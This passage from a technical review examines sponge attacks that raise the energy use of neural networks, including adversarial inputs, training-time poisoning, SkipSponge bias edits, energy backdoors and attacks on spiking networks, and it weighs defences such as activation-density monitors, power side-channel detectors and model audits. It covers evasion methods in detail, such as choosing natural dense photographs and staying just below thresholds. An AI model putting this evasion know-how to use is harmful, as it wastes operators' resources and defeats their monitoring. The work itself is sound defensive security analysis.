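Attempts to reproduce the published results on sponge examples have had mixed success, even in simulation. Te Lintelo and colleagues failed to reproduce them, while Müller and Quiring came close to the published densities and took this as a sign that their set-up was valid.

For the genetic algorithm, however, the average difference of 0.038 is about half the effect, because the method itself raises density by only 0.07 to 0.08 on most of the networks they tested. The figures for ResNet-18 show where the two studies part ways:

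| Density after ReLU, ResNet-18 | Natural photographs | Genetic algorithm | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | 0.596 | 0.599 | 0.685 |
| Müller and Quiring | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 |

The gradient method produced similar increases over natural photographs in both studies, 15% in the original and 14% in the new one. The genetic algorithm had almost no effect on this network in the original study, but Müller and Quiring got a 13% increase from their version. Their results support the claim that an input can reduce activation sparsity, and suggest that the genetic algorithm works better than its inventors reported.

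The two groups may not contradict each other. Te Lintelo and colleagues do not say which figures they failed to match, but their own work is about energy, where the original increase for image classifiers was at most 3%. Müller and Quiring measured only density. Nobody has yet independently confirmed the 3% figure, but it is small enough that whether it holds matters little to most defenders.

### Which current models have zeros to lose?

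Many newer networks do not use ReLU. Language models such as PaLM, LLaMA and Falcon use smoother functions, usually GELU or SiLU. GELU multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For x = −1, ReLU returns 0, but GELU returns about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27, which a chip with zero-skipping has to process like any other number. Apart from rounding, GELU and SiLU return exactly zero only when x is zero.

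Te Lintelo and colleagues tested the effect on energy use by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The energy ratio of the clean networks rose close to 1, so an attack had no saving left to remove.

Switching to such a function would be a strange defence, since it would bring the full increase in energy use on every input. For the VGG-16 network that sponge poisoning affected most, the switch could increase energy use slightly more than the attack did.

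Language models could become exposed to these attacks again as engineers put zeros back into them to save energy, either by replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU or its square, or by adding a training penalty that favours zeros. Raha and colleagues cite OPT, a language model that already uses ReLU and has more than 90% zeros in its feed-forward layers, the blocks that process each token separately. They also cite ProSparse, a method for retraining existing models, which reached up to 89.3% zeros in versions of LLaMA 2 with little loss of accuracy.

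An attack could add far more work to such a model than to an image classifier. With 89.3% zeros, only 10.7% of the activations need multiplying by the next layer's weights. If an attacker made every activation non-zero, that multiplication would take 9.3 times as much work. The increase for the whole model would be smaller, because the work in other parts, such as the attention layers, does not depend on these zeros.

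The effect would also depend on how many tokens the system processes at once. For a single token, a zero activation lets the system skip fetching a row of weights from memory. For a batch, it must fetch the row if the activation is nonzero for any token. If each neuron were active for 10% of tokens, independently of the others, a batch of 32 tokens would require about 97% of the rows. Real activations overlap more than that, but a busy server may still have lost much of this saving before any attack begins, whereas a phone serving one user has not.

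These are upper limits, and the published attacks on image classifiers show that an attacker may fall well short of them. Cinà and colleagues and te Lintelo and colleagues tested their attacks only on networks that process images, so their results do not show how many zeros an attacker could remove from a language model before its text got worse. Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that their attack is still relevant, citing evidence that ReLU works well in transformers. Future models could plausibly be exposed for that reason, but a model that uses GELU or SiLU today has little activation sparsity to attack, and inputs that provoke very long answers are a more pressing problem for its owner.

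### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks depend on inactivity more than any ReLU network does. Their neurons send brief pulses (spikes) instead of numbers. Each neuron accumulates incoming spikes until it reaches a threshold, then sends a spike to every neuron it connects to. Each delivery counts as one synaptic operation. On chips built for these networks, a neuron that isn't spiking uses almost no energy, so engineers consider spiking networks for always-on, battery-powered sensors.

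*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* describes two attacks that alter the inputs of spiking neural networks. The first computes a separate change for each recording, adding or deleting input events so that more neurons fire while the predicted class stays the same. The second computes a single pattern in advance and applies it to everything the sensor records. An attacker could apply the pattern by tampering with the sensor's driver or by placing a fixed light in front of the camera. The table gives results for three networks, one for digits filmed by an event camera (which records only changes in brightness), one for spoken digits, and one for hand gestures.

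| Network | Synaptic operations, separate change | Accuracy, clean → attacked | Synaptic operations, fixed pattern | Accuracy, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed digits | 1.50× | 98.2% → 97.7% | 1.19× | 98.2% → 90.2% |
| Spoken digits | 1.61× | 76.2% → 76.1% | 1.24× | 76.2% → 65.8% |
| Hand gestures | 2.60× | 86.7% → 85.2% | 1.09× | 86.7% → 81.1% |

The first attack had a larger effect than any achieved with sponge examples on image classifiers, and it preserved the predicted class in at least 98% of cases. For the gesture network, it changed only about 0.1% of the input positions. But finding that change took an average of four minutes on a data-centre graphics processor for a 1.45-second recording. An attacker could prepare a few such recordings but could not alter a live stream this way. The fixed pattern works on a live stream, but it produces a much smaller increase and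 a drop in accuracy that an owner might notice.

An earlier attack, SpikeAttack, increased the number of spikes by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5, but on ordinary images converted into spikes. Testing on data from event cameras and simulated hearing sensors matters because spiking networks are best suited to these inputs.

The energy figures for the 2026 attacks are estimates. The researchers multiplied the number of synaptic operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published energy per operation on Loihi 1, an Intel research chip, and left measurements on the chip for future work. By this method, the stronger attack raises the gesture network's average energy use from 8.98 to 22.22 millijoules per recording. The estimate excludes the energy needed to update the neurons' internal state and the power the chip draws when idle. If these made up half of the total without an attack and stayed constant under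 attack, a 2.6-fold increase in synaptic operations would raise total energy use only 1.8-fold.

The absolute amounts are also small. For a device that classifies one gesture per second, the fixed pattern would add about 70 joules a day, or 7 watt-hours a year, which is less than half the capacity of a typical phone battery. This could shorten the battery life of a tiny sensor that has to run for months on one charge, but it would be hard to notice in the normal consumption of almost any other device.

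## Can a monitor recognise a costly input from its activations?

A monitor could measure the density of non-zero activations after ReLU for each input and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. The operator can set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs, without any examples of attacks. An attacker cannot hide a sponge example from the monitor altogether, because the attack is designed to increase this density. But some ordinary inputs to image classifiers reach the same density, and the monitor is useful only if this is rare.

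Such a monitor can only detect unusual inputs to a clean model. Sponge poisoning and SkipSponge raise activation density for nearly every input, so an operator who sets the threshold on a tampered model will treat the higher density as normal. The energy backdoor targets particular inputs, but its effect is smaller than the ordinary variation between clean images.

### Why ordinary pictures can resemble an attack

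Müller and Quiring noticed large areas of even colour in the images produced by both of Shumailov and colleagues' search methods, and in the ImageNet photographs with the highest density. They measured this flatness by sliding a small window across each image, taking the standard deviation of the pixels at each position and averaging the results. Flatter images tended to have a higher density in ResNet-18.

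The cause is the zero threshold. A flat picture narrows the spread of values around zero, so a channel with a negative threshold lets more of them through ReLU. Even a threshold of −0.1 is enough, since it passes about 54% of normally distributed values when their standard deviation is 1 and about 84% when it is 0.1.

In a channel with a threshold of +0.1, the same narrowing cuts the share from 46% to 16%, so flat pictures raise the overall density only because negative thresholds are more common. If 60% of channels had a threshold of −0.1 and 40% had +0.1, narrowing the distribution would raise the overall share from 51% to 57%. The measured increases are similar in size. They arise mostly in the early layers because the input's influence on the values shrinks with depth.

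Photographs of the sky or of fish under water, which Müller and Quiring give as examples of naturally uniform images, have the same effect. A high density therefore indicates a uniform image, whether or not an attacker sent it.

Activation density also depends more on the picture than on the network. Müller and Quiring ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by density in each of seven classifiers and compared the rankings in pairs. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.636, which means that two photographs fall in the same order in two networks about 82% of the time. An attacker can therefore use a public network to choose dense pictures and send them to a different network without measuring density there.

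### Where would the threshold go?

Müller and Quiring based two attacks on these observations. The first draws every pixel from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2/255, which produces an almost uniform image. The second runs a collection of photographs through a network and keeps those with the densest activations. The table compares the average density after ReLU for both attacks with the results of Müller and Quiring's versions of the older search methods.

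| Network | All photographs | 100 densest photographs | Genetic algorithm | Gradient method | Synthetic uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.680 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.575 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.555 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.462 |
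| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.684 |

On ResNet-18, the 100 densest photographs have an average density of 0.680, higher than the images from either search method. A threshold of 0.66 would catch most of the images from both methods, but it would also flag most or all of those photographs. Raising the threshold to 0.70 would avoid flagging most photographs and still catch most of the synthetic uniform images, but it would miss the images from both search methods.

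The overlap varies between networks. On the three DenseNets, another family of image classifiers, the images from the search methods are clearly denser than the densest photographs. On DenseNet-201, a threshold of 0.54 would separate the two groups. A density monitor might therefore work reasonably well on some networks, as long as the attacker does not use real photographs, which are within the natural range by definition.

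A monitor that accepts any density in the natural range still limits the attacker to that range. On DenseNet-201, this reduces the largest possible increase in density from 16% above the average photograph to about 7%. On ResNet-18, it gives almost no protection, because the densest photographs are 15% above the average, which is as much as the gradient method achieved in the original study. That increase raised simulated energy use by 3%.

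### How many false alarms would there be?

The 100 densest photographs are 0.2% of the 50,000 that Müller and Quiring tested. If a service classified a million similar pictures a day and its monitor flagged the same share of them, it would raise 2,000 false alarms a day. Checking them at one minute each would take 33 hours. If the service also received 1,000 sponge examples that day and the monitor caught them all, two-thirds of the alarms would still be false.

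The true rate could be higher, because Müller and Quiring do not report how many photographs exceed a density of 0.67. As a rough estimate, if the densities in ResNet-18 are normally distributed, their averages of 0.592 overall and 0.680 for the top 0.2% imply a standard deviation of about 0.028. A threshold of 0.672, the average for the gradient method, would flag about 0.2% of photographs but miss roughly half of the attack images. Lowering it to 0.65 would catch nearly all of them but raise false alarms to about 18,000 a day. Raising it to 0.70 would reduce false alarms to about 50 a day.

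The operator could detect attacks more reliably by averaging the density over all the pictures from one sender. Under the same assumption, the average for 25 unrelated photographs has a standard deviation of only 0.006, so a sender whose pictures average 0.67 would stand out clearly. But one person's photographs are usually related, so a diver or the owner of a weather camera would stand out too. An attacker could also avoid detection by using many accounts or mixing in ordinary pictures.

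The monitor also raises its alarm too late to save the extra energy an input uses, because its count is complete only once the network has processed that input. The alarm can still help the operator block the sender. Counting only in the early layers would let the chip stop partway, but the monitor would then refuse some legitimate users' pictures of the sky.

Synthetic uniform images are easier to stop because a program can measure the contrast between pixels before the network runs, and real photographs rarely have so little contrast.

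### Has anyone tested a density monitor?

Gu and colleagues, citing Müller and Quiring, describe activation-sparsity monitoring as a "lightweight, architecture-agnostic anomaly signal" for sponge inputs. They list it among the defences with direct evidence, which they define as those evaluated against a measured quantity, in this case computational work.

The cited paper does not support this. It presents two attacks and explains why they work, but it does not set an alarm threshold or measure how many attacks a monitor would catch or how many ordinary inputs it would flag. Müller and Quiring suggest using their findings to save energy, not to detect attacks. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 on 2,510 flat photographs, and sparsity on other flat photographs rose by 4.5% on average. The description "architecture-agnostic" is also doubtful, because the overlap differs so much between ResNet-18 and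 the DenseNets.

Gu and colleagues list no other activation monitor for sponge inputs, so the method remains untested for image classifiers, and there is some evidence against it.

A monitor that used more than the total might do better. Müller and Quiring recorded the mean and standard deviation of the values entering batch normalisation in each channel, and found that sponge examples gave narrower distributions closer to zero. But they compared sponge examples with random noise and the 100 least dense photographs, which are the easiest cases to tell apart. A defender would need to separate sponge examples from the densest photographs, which are dense because of the same mechanism. Nobody appears to have checked whether these two groups differ in any channels.

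Spiking networks give a monitor a more useful signal to measure. The attacks in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* that compute a separate change for each recording raised the number of spikes by a factor of 1.80 to 2.46. A device could count its own spikes and compare the total with its usual level. The attack's objective includes a term that keeps the number of altered input positions small, to make detection from the inputs less likely, but this term cannot hide the extra spikes inside the network.

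The fixed pattern is harder to spot. It raised the spike count by 39% for filmed digits and 33% for spoken digits, but by only 5% for hand gestures. Whether a monitor could detect such changes depends on how much the count varies between clean recordings. For filmed digits, timing might also reveal the pattern, because the network reached its final answer about 42 time steps later than usual, out of 300.

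The harm from false alarms has been measured for one monitor described by Gu and colleagues, TrackShield, although it counts tracked objects rather than monitoring activations. It protects software that follows objects through a video against attacks that flood it with phantom objects. When the counts look abnormal, TrackShield blocks new tracks and deletes suspicious ones. On ordinary video, a cautious alarm setting lowered a standard tracking score by about one point, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.2 to 14.7.

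An attacker can also aim to stay below any fixed threshold. Gu and colleagues make this point about detectors in general and cite an attack on reasoning models that evaded three kinds of detector more than 98% of the time.

### Repeated queries

A service can check a sender's history instead of the activations, for instance by storing a short fingerprint of each input and counting repeats. Müller and Quiring expect such repetition to be easy to detect, so they add a little random noise to their uniform images instead of sending the same flat image repeatedly.

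That noise defeats a check for exact copies but not a check for similar images, because two images drawn with the same average brightness differ at a typical pixel by only about 1% of the brightness range. The attacker can respond by varying the average brightness between images, which has very little effect on density.

Real photographs are even harder to catch this way, because they need not resemble each other. An attacker who keeps the 0.2% of a million photographs with the densest activations has 2,000 different pictures, and can make more by cropping or flipping them. In Müller and Quiring's tests, the older search methods took between 23 minutes and more than two hours per image, depending on the network. Choosing photographs took between 0.6 and 8 seconds per image, and generating a uniform image took almost no time. An attacker can now use a new sponge example for every query to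 an image classifier, so the objection Cinà and colleagues raised in 2022, that this would take too much computation, no longer holds for these networks.

A history of queries can also reveal an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. When the genetic algorithm is run against a remote service, it sends many slightly altered versions of the same images and measures the response to each. *Mind the Gap* (2025) presents a detector for attacks that search in this way for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a model give a wrong answer. The detector looks for characteristic patterns in how one query differs from the next. The same principle might expose a search for sponge examples, but not if the attacker selects photographs on their own computer, because that search sends no queries to the service.

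### Power readings and hardware counters

The owner of a device can also measure it from the outside. Several research groups have built detectors that read a chip's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or built-in event counters. These detectors were designed to catch adversarial examples, although they seem well suited to catching attacks on energy use.

Paul and Zuzak (2026) obtained the most accurate results in *AdvScan*, using two small microcontrollers. Before deployment, they recorded the power drawn while the chip processed ordinary inputs from each class. They kept one recording per class as a template and calculated how closely the others correlated with it. For each new input, the detector compares the input's power recording with the template for the class the network predicted. It raises an alarm if an ordinary input would be extremely unlikely to match the template so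 poorly.

In 318,400 tests on images and spoken commands, the detector missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. Paul and Zuzak then tried an attacker who knows the alarm threshold and weakens the change to the input until it no longer triggers the alarm. By that point, the network always gave the right answer again. This attacker did not try to shape the power trace, which would be a harder test of the detector.

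The detector's lack of false alarms is a little puzzling. It uses a one-sample t-test with an alarm threshold of p = 0.00001. With 100 reference values, the textbook version of that test would flag any new recording at least half a standard deviation from their average, which includes more than half of ordinary recordings. The software presumably compared each recording with the spread of the individual reference values instead.

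These error rates are weak evidence of how well the detector would catch sponge examples, because the tests covered only attacks that cause a wrong label. The detector can flag those attacks because the activity inside the network does not fit the predicted class. A dense photograph that the network labels correctly has no such mismatch, although a synthetic uniform image might, since it resembles no class.

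The detector also discards the information that would be most useful for detecting energy attacks. Paul and Zuzak filter each recording to a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, which removes the average power. They then compare it with a template using correlation, which measures similarity in shape and ignores size, so a recording that is 3% higher throughout matches just as well. They also record only the network's last layer, where adversarial examples stand out most, while sponge examples have their main effect in the first few layers. A detector for energy attacks would have to measure total energy over the whole network.

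*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) used a probe to record the electromagnetic emissions of a reconfigurable chip. Its detector, trained only on ordinary inputs, also looks for activity that does not fit the predicted class. On small pictures of clothing, it caught over 90% of adversarial examples from five attacks, with a false-alarm rate below 10%. At a rate close to 10%, a service with a million inputs a day would get almost 100,000 false alarms a day. Ding and colleagues argue that attackers would find it extremely hard to control the emissions because they depend on the computation in a complicated way. That is plausible for an attacker trying to imitate another class, but one who sends an ordinary photograph does not need to control the emissions.

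*AdvHunter* (2024) uses hardware performance counters, which count events inside a processor, such as failed attempts to find data in its fast local memory. It models normal readings as a mixture of bell curves and flags inputs whose readings fit the mixture poorly as possibly adversarial. Like the other two detectors, it needs no access to the network's parameters.

Counters may be the most promising of these signals for detecting energy attacks, because a chip designer can choose what they count. *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses* recommends counters for AI workloads as a passive way to detect anomalies on small devices with little overhead. A chip with zero-skipping could count skipped multiplications, which would directly measure an attack's effect on sparsity. The count would also be low for a harmless photograph of the sky, because processing it does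 use a lot of energy.

### What does monitoring cost?

Counting activations takes little computation. For a standard-size image, ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiplications and has about 2.3 million ReLU outputs, so checking every output adds roughly 0.1% to the number of operations. The percentage increase in energy should be smaller, because a check uses less energy than a multiplication and a chip with zero-skipping has to find the zeros anyway.

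Even so, the monitor may use more energy than it could save. If 1% of inputs are sponge examples and each uses 3% more energy than an ordinary picture, they raise total energy use by 0.03%. To save energy overall, the monitor would have to use less than that and stop every attack before the network processed it. Staff would also need time to check the alarms.

The external detectors use far more energy. The network that Paul and Zuzak timed takes 0.96 milliseconds per input, and running the detector on the same microcontroller adds 1.64 milliseconds. If the chip draws about the same power for both tasks, each answer takes 2.7 times as much energy as it would without the detector. Using this detector to stop a 3% increase would therefore waste far more energy than the attack.

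Moving the analysis to a second microcontroller avoids the delay, but that chip also needs power, and an alarm takes between 13 and 871 milliseconds depending on the connection. Paul and Zuzak list a detection time of 169 milliseconds for the electromagnetic detector, which also requires a probe and recording equipment next to the device. Such overhead can be reasonable where a wrong answer is dangerous, as in a driver-assistance camera, but is hard to justify when the only aim is to save energy.

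## Can inspecting a model show that it has been tampered with?

Sponge poisoning and SkipSponge change a model's parameters, so a buyer can look for signs of them before using the model. One way is to run ordinary images through the model and record what share of each layer's neurons is active. Unlike a monitor, which checks each input separately, the buyer can average over many images, which removes most of the variation between them.

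In the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, single CIFAR-10 images had energy ratios from 0.850 to 0.883 in a clean ResNet-18 and from 0.856 to 0.889 in a sponge-poisoned one, so one image is weak evidence of which model processed it. The averages were 0.866 and 0.871. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 0.004, and an average over 100 images is accurate to about 0.0004. That is easily enough to tell the two models apart if the buyer has both, but a buyer with only one doesn't know what its average should be.

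### Layer-by-layer traces

Te Lintelo and colleagues plotted the share of active neurons in each layer for three versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10: a clean model, one altered by SkipSponge and one trained with sponge poisoning. Sponge poisoning raised the share in every layer by 10% to 50% (apparently percentage points), to more than 99% in some layers. SkipSponge left the share unchanged in some layers and raised it by as little as a few points in others. They conclude that a victim could easily detect sponge poisoning this way, but not SkipSponge.

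A ReLU layer with more than 99% of its neurons active would look suspicious even without a clean model for comparison, because it would pass on almost everything it receives unchanged. In AlexNet, by contrast, 37% to 81% of the values after ReLU are non-zero.

But the buyer has to measure after ReLU or max pooling. Cinà and colleagues plotted similar traces for ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Some of the ReLU and max-pooling layers reached 100%, while the convolutions were always active.

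The evidence that SkipSponge is hard to detect is weaker than it looks. The published plot covers one network on one dataset, and te Lintelo and colleagues say the others behaved similarly but do not show them. They did not set an alarm threshold or count missed attacks and false alarms. Their plot also includes the clean model, and a buyer who had that model could easily detect a rise of a few points. Running the same images through two identical networks gives practically identical counts, so even a small difference means someone has changed the parameters.

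The comparison is also uneven. On this network, SkipSponge raised energy use by 4.0% and sponge poisoning by 32.6%, so sponge poisoning should change activation statistics more. A fairer test would weaken sponge poisoning until it also added 4%. Gu and colleagues repeat in their survey that SkipSponge changes these statistics far less, but they do not mention the difference in strength.

### Can the biases reveal the attack?

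A defender who knows how SkipSponge works can examine the biases directly. Te Lintelo and colleagues calculated the mean bias of each batch normalisation layer in the same three models. In every layer that SkipSponge could target, it left the mean closer to the clean model's than sponge poisoning did.

This result was almost inevitable, because SkipSponge edits a copy of the clean model, whereas sponge poisoning trains a new network from random starting values. Two training runs without an attack would also produce different biases. Te Lintelo and colleagues mention training from scratch as a likely cause, but they did not include a second clean model, so their plot can't show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

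A mean is also a poor way to find a few changed values. If an attacker raises 4 of a layer's 64 biases by 1 each, the mean rises by only 0.06. A defender who has the original model can subtract the original biases from the current ones and find the four changes.

An inspector who doesn't have the original model may not notice the changed biases. SkipSponge starts with the channels with the lowest average values and raises each bias by at most two standard deviations of that channel's values. In a channel with γ = 1, it might raise β from −1 to +1, and the same layer may well contain unmodified channels with β near +1.

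Batch normalisation might let a defender check for tampering without a copy of the original model. If an attacker raises biases in the first layer, the values that reach the second layer change, but the mean and variance stored there during training stay the same. The defender could run ordinary images through the model and compare the stored mean and variance with those of the actual values.

Te Lintelo and colleagues did not try this check, and it has weaknesses. A mismatch can also arise because the defender's images differ from the training images. An attacker could remove the mismatch by recalculating the stored values after the edit, although this might undo part of the energy increase in later layers. The check would not help against sponge poisoning, because a poisoned model records its statistics while the attack is under way.

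### Why layer percentages can mislead

A chart of layer percentages gives every layer the same space, but the layers differ greatly in size. When VGG-16 processes a 32 × 32 pixel image, its first layer has 65,536 activations (64 channels with 1,024 positions each), while each of its last convolutional layers has 2,048 (512 channels with four positions each).

If an attack raises the share of active neurons in the first layer by 3 percentage points, about 1,966 more neurons become active. A rise of 50 points in one of the last three layers adds only 1,024, although it looks almost 17 times as large on the chart. The network's 13 convolutional layers have 276,480 outputs. The first two layers produce 47% of them and the last three produce 2%, but a simple average of the layer percentages gives the last three a weight of 23%.

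This difference in size helps explain why SkipSponge's small change in the first layer caused most of its energy increase.

Counting active neurons still does not measure energy, because some neurons require more computation than others. In VGG-16, which uses 3 × 3 kernels, an active neuron in the first layer contributes to 64 kernels at nine positions each, which takes 576 multiplications (slightly fewer at the edge of the picture). In a late layer followed by another convolution, an active neuron contributes to 512 kernels at four positions each, which takes 2,048 multiplications.

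| Change | Extra active neurons | Multiplications per neuron | Extra multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, +3 points | 1,966 | 576 | 1.1 million |
| Late layer, +50 points | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million |

By this measure, the change in the late layer is larger after all. Memory traffic can alter the order again, depending on which fetches the chip skips when it skips a multiplication. A buyer should therefore estimate the energy use of the whole network and use the layer trace mainly to find where an increase comes from.

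### The missing baseline

A buyer who pays someone else to train a model usually has no clean copy of it. Cinà and colleagues argue that such a buyer can't set a strict energy limit in advance, because the normal level depends on the network and the data. Their six clean models had energy ratios from 0.627 to 0.767.

Their own results are more encouraging than this argument implies. They trained 24 poisoned models for their main comparison, and the lowest energy ratio among them was 0.811. A limit of 0.79 would have accepted all six clean models and rejected every poisoned one. But six clean models are too few to establish that the limit is safe. Even if they were a random sample, no false alarms in six would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39% (at 95% confidence).

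The limit also fails on models from another research group. The four clean models in the survey by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues have ratios from 0.807 to 0.868, so a buyer using this limit would reject them all. Their clean ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has a ratio of 0.866, which is higher than those of two poisoned versions that Cinà and colleagues trained (0.840 and 0.847).

Image size may explain part of this gap. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues estimate that their clean ResNet-18 uses 50.6 millijoules per image on CIFAR-10 and 50.9 on Tiny ImageNet, although the original Tiny ImageNet pictures have four times as many pixels. Both figures are close to the 51.7 millijoules that Shumailov and colleagues calculated for ImageNet photographs. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues therefore probably enlarged all their pictures to a common size, whereas Cinà and colleagues used small ones. A useful baseline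 has to match the delivered model in architecture, training data and image size, and the buyer has to measure both with the same version of the simulator.

Even a well-matched baseline is not exact, because two clean training runs produce slightly different models. Suppose clean models have an average ratio of 0.750, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs. A limit three standard deviations above the average, at 0.765, would rarely reject a clean model and would catch any attack that raises the ratio by more than 2%. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the same rule would put the limit at 0.81 and miss increases of up to 8%.

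SkipSponge increased energy use by 3% to 4% on CIFAR-10, so it would probably fail the first test and pass the second. Cinà and colleagues report a single ratio for each clean model, with no repeated runs, so their results do not show which case is more realistic.

### Staying below the limit

An attacker who knows the buyer's limit can aim just below it by stopping SkipSponge early or by retraining a sponge-poisoned model with a lower λ. When Cinà and colleagues reduced λ from 2.5 to 1 for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with the attacker controlling 15% of the updates, the energy ratio fell from 0.894 to 0.811.

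A single limit for all models leaves some far more exposed than others. With a limit of 0.80, an attacker could raise the energy use of ResNet-18 on GTSRB by only 4%, because the clean model is already at 0.767. The attacker could raise the energy use of VGG-16 on CelebA by 28%, because that model starts at 0.627.

A limit based on a good baseline is useful even if it never catches an attacker. If the limit is 2% above the clean level, an attacker who stays within it can add at most 2% on the kind of images that the buyer tests.

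### Is a triggered attack silent on clean data?

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger of an energy backdoor might test the model with ordinary images and measure nothing unusual. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues built a backdoor that stayed hidden from such a test in only one of four cases. The table compares its average energy ratios on ordinary images with those of sponge poisoning.

| Network and dataset | Clean model | Sponge-poisoned model | Backdoored model |
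|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.866 | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.868 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.822 | 0.820 |
| MobileNet-V2, Tiny ImageNet | 0.807 | 0.826 | 0.823 |

For ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored model used more energy on ordinary images than the sponge-poisoned one, which is not designed to avoid detection. In the other two cases where the ratio rose, the backdoored model used only slightly less energy than the poisoned one. These increases are small, between 0.7% and 2.0%, so a buyer would need a very precise baseline to detect them. The first row shows that a backdoor can also pass such a test completely.

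A defender could instead search for the trigger. Some detectors of ordinary backdoors look for a small change to the input that makes the model assign the same label to almost every image. A clean model should not react so strongly to a small change, so finding such a change is a sign of tampering.

The same idea works less well for energy, because a clean network can also have inputs that raise its energy use, such as the almost uniform images that raised ResNet-18's more than the trigger did. A search would therefore find such patterns even in a network with no backdoor.

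MobileNet-V2 might be an easier case. On CIFAR-10, triggered images reached a ratio of 0.831 on the backdoored model, while the most effective of the four input attacks that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues tried on the clean model reached 0.821. On Tiny ImageNet, the ratios were 0.832 and 0.812. A defender would still need clean models of the same kind to know how high an input can normally push the ratio.

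### What would a trusted reference add?

With a trusted copy of the original model, a defender can detect any change to the parameters. This would help against someone who downloads a public model, applies SkipSponge and uploads it again. The original is still available from its first publisher, so the defender can compare the two files without running the model on any images.

The defender can check for tampering without a full copy of the original. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing a single bias produces a completely different one. If the publisher lists the fingerprint somewhere the attacker cannot alter, anyone can calculate the fingerprint of a downloaded file and check that it matches.

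A digital signature protects the fingerprint. The publisher signs it with a secret key, and users check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this file, but not that they trained the model honestly. A malicious training company can therefore sign a sponge-poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. An insider who edits the model before the company signs it would also go undetected by this check.

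Legitimate changes to a model complicate these checks. Converting a model to 8-bit integers to run on a phone changes nearly every stored number, so the file no longer matches the original fingerprint. Whoever converts the model has to check the original signature and then sign the new version. If one company in the chain skips this, later users can't tell an honest conversion from a malicious edit.

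### Checking the training itself

The buyer of a sponge-poisoned model has no clean original to compare it with, because the attacker poisoned it during training. The buyer could train a second model on the same data and use its energy ratio as a baseline, but this would take as much computing power as the training they paid someone else to do. Cinà and colleagues consider the most exposed buyers to be those who lack the computing power to train a model. A single retrained model also would not show how much the ratio varies between untampered training runs, so the buyer would ideally train several.

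Repeating only part of the training would take less computation. The buyer could require the training company to hand over its code, its settings and saved copies of the model from different stages. The buyer would then pick a few stages at random, continue the training from the saved copy at the start of each and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. Repeating 2 of 100 passes through the data would take about 2% of the computation used for the full training.

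This check should work against sponge poisoning as Cinà and colleagues describe it, because every full pass through the data includes altered updates. It would be less effective against an attacker who applies the extra term in only a few passes, since a random sample could miss them. Small rounding differences between computers also prevent untampered runs from matching exactly, so the buyer would have to allow some deviation. Cinà and colleagues did not test such a check.

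### An energy audit on acceptance

Cinà and colleagues call for controls that examine a model's energy use as well as its accuracy. A buyer could set requirements for both in the contract and test the model on private images before accepting it. These images should resemble those the model will process later, because activation density depends strongly on the image. A few hundred would be enough to measure the average density precisely, as the ResNet-18 figures show.

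The buyer should also measure energy on the chip that will run the model, because an attack may raise energy use much less there than in the simulator. If the chip doesn't skip zero activations, the buyer doesn't need to audit for attacks on sparsity.

An audit has a practical advantage over a detector because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone acted maliciously. A model that exceeds the agreed limit fails, whether the cause is an attack or careless training. Agreeing on the limit is difficult because one that is too low will exclude legitimate models, and one that is too high leaves room for an attack. For a common network and dataset, the buyer might find published energy ratios from several independent groups, but the test conditions would have to match closely.

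The audit also covers only the file that the buyer tested. If an insider later alters the model with SkipSponge, the audit result does not apply to the altered version. The buyer can detect such a change by recording the file's fingerprint at the time of the audit and checking it whenever the system loads the model.

### Has anyone published a detector for sponge-poisoned models?

Neither of the two main surveys lists a way to detect tampering by inspecting the model. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only proposed defence against energy attacks was DefQ, which filters input images to protect networks that can stop early on easy inputs. Gu and colleagues compiled a much longer list of defences in 2026, but it includes no method for inspecting a model on delivery. They point out that defences which examine inputs find nothing unusual when the attacker has changed the model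 instead.

Researchers have made more progress on detecting backdoors that change a model's behaviour. AI News describes a Microsoft scanner for language models that looks for memory leaks and unusual patterns of attention. It needs access to the model's weights and its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. The scanner detects backdoors but does not remove them, so the main option after an alarm is to discard the model. There is no reason to expect the same signs in an image classifier that labels everything correctly but has too few zeros in its activations.

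A convincing test of a detector for energy attacks would need many separately trained models. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a researcher would need to test about 60 clean models and get no false alarms. The test should also include attacks of different strengths and an adaptive attacker. A university group could easily train that many models for a small network such as ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

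## Can regularised fine-tuning repair a model, and at what cost?

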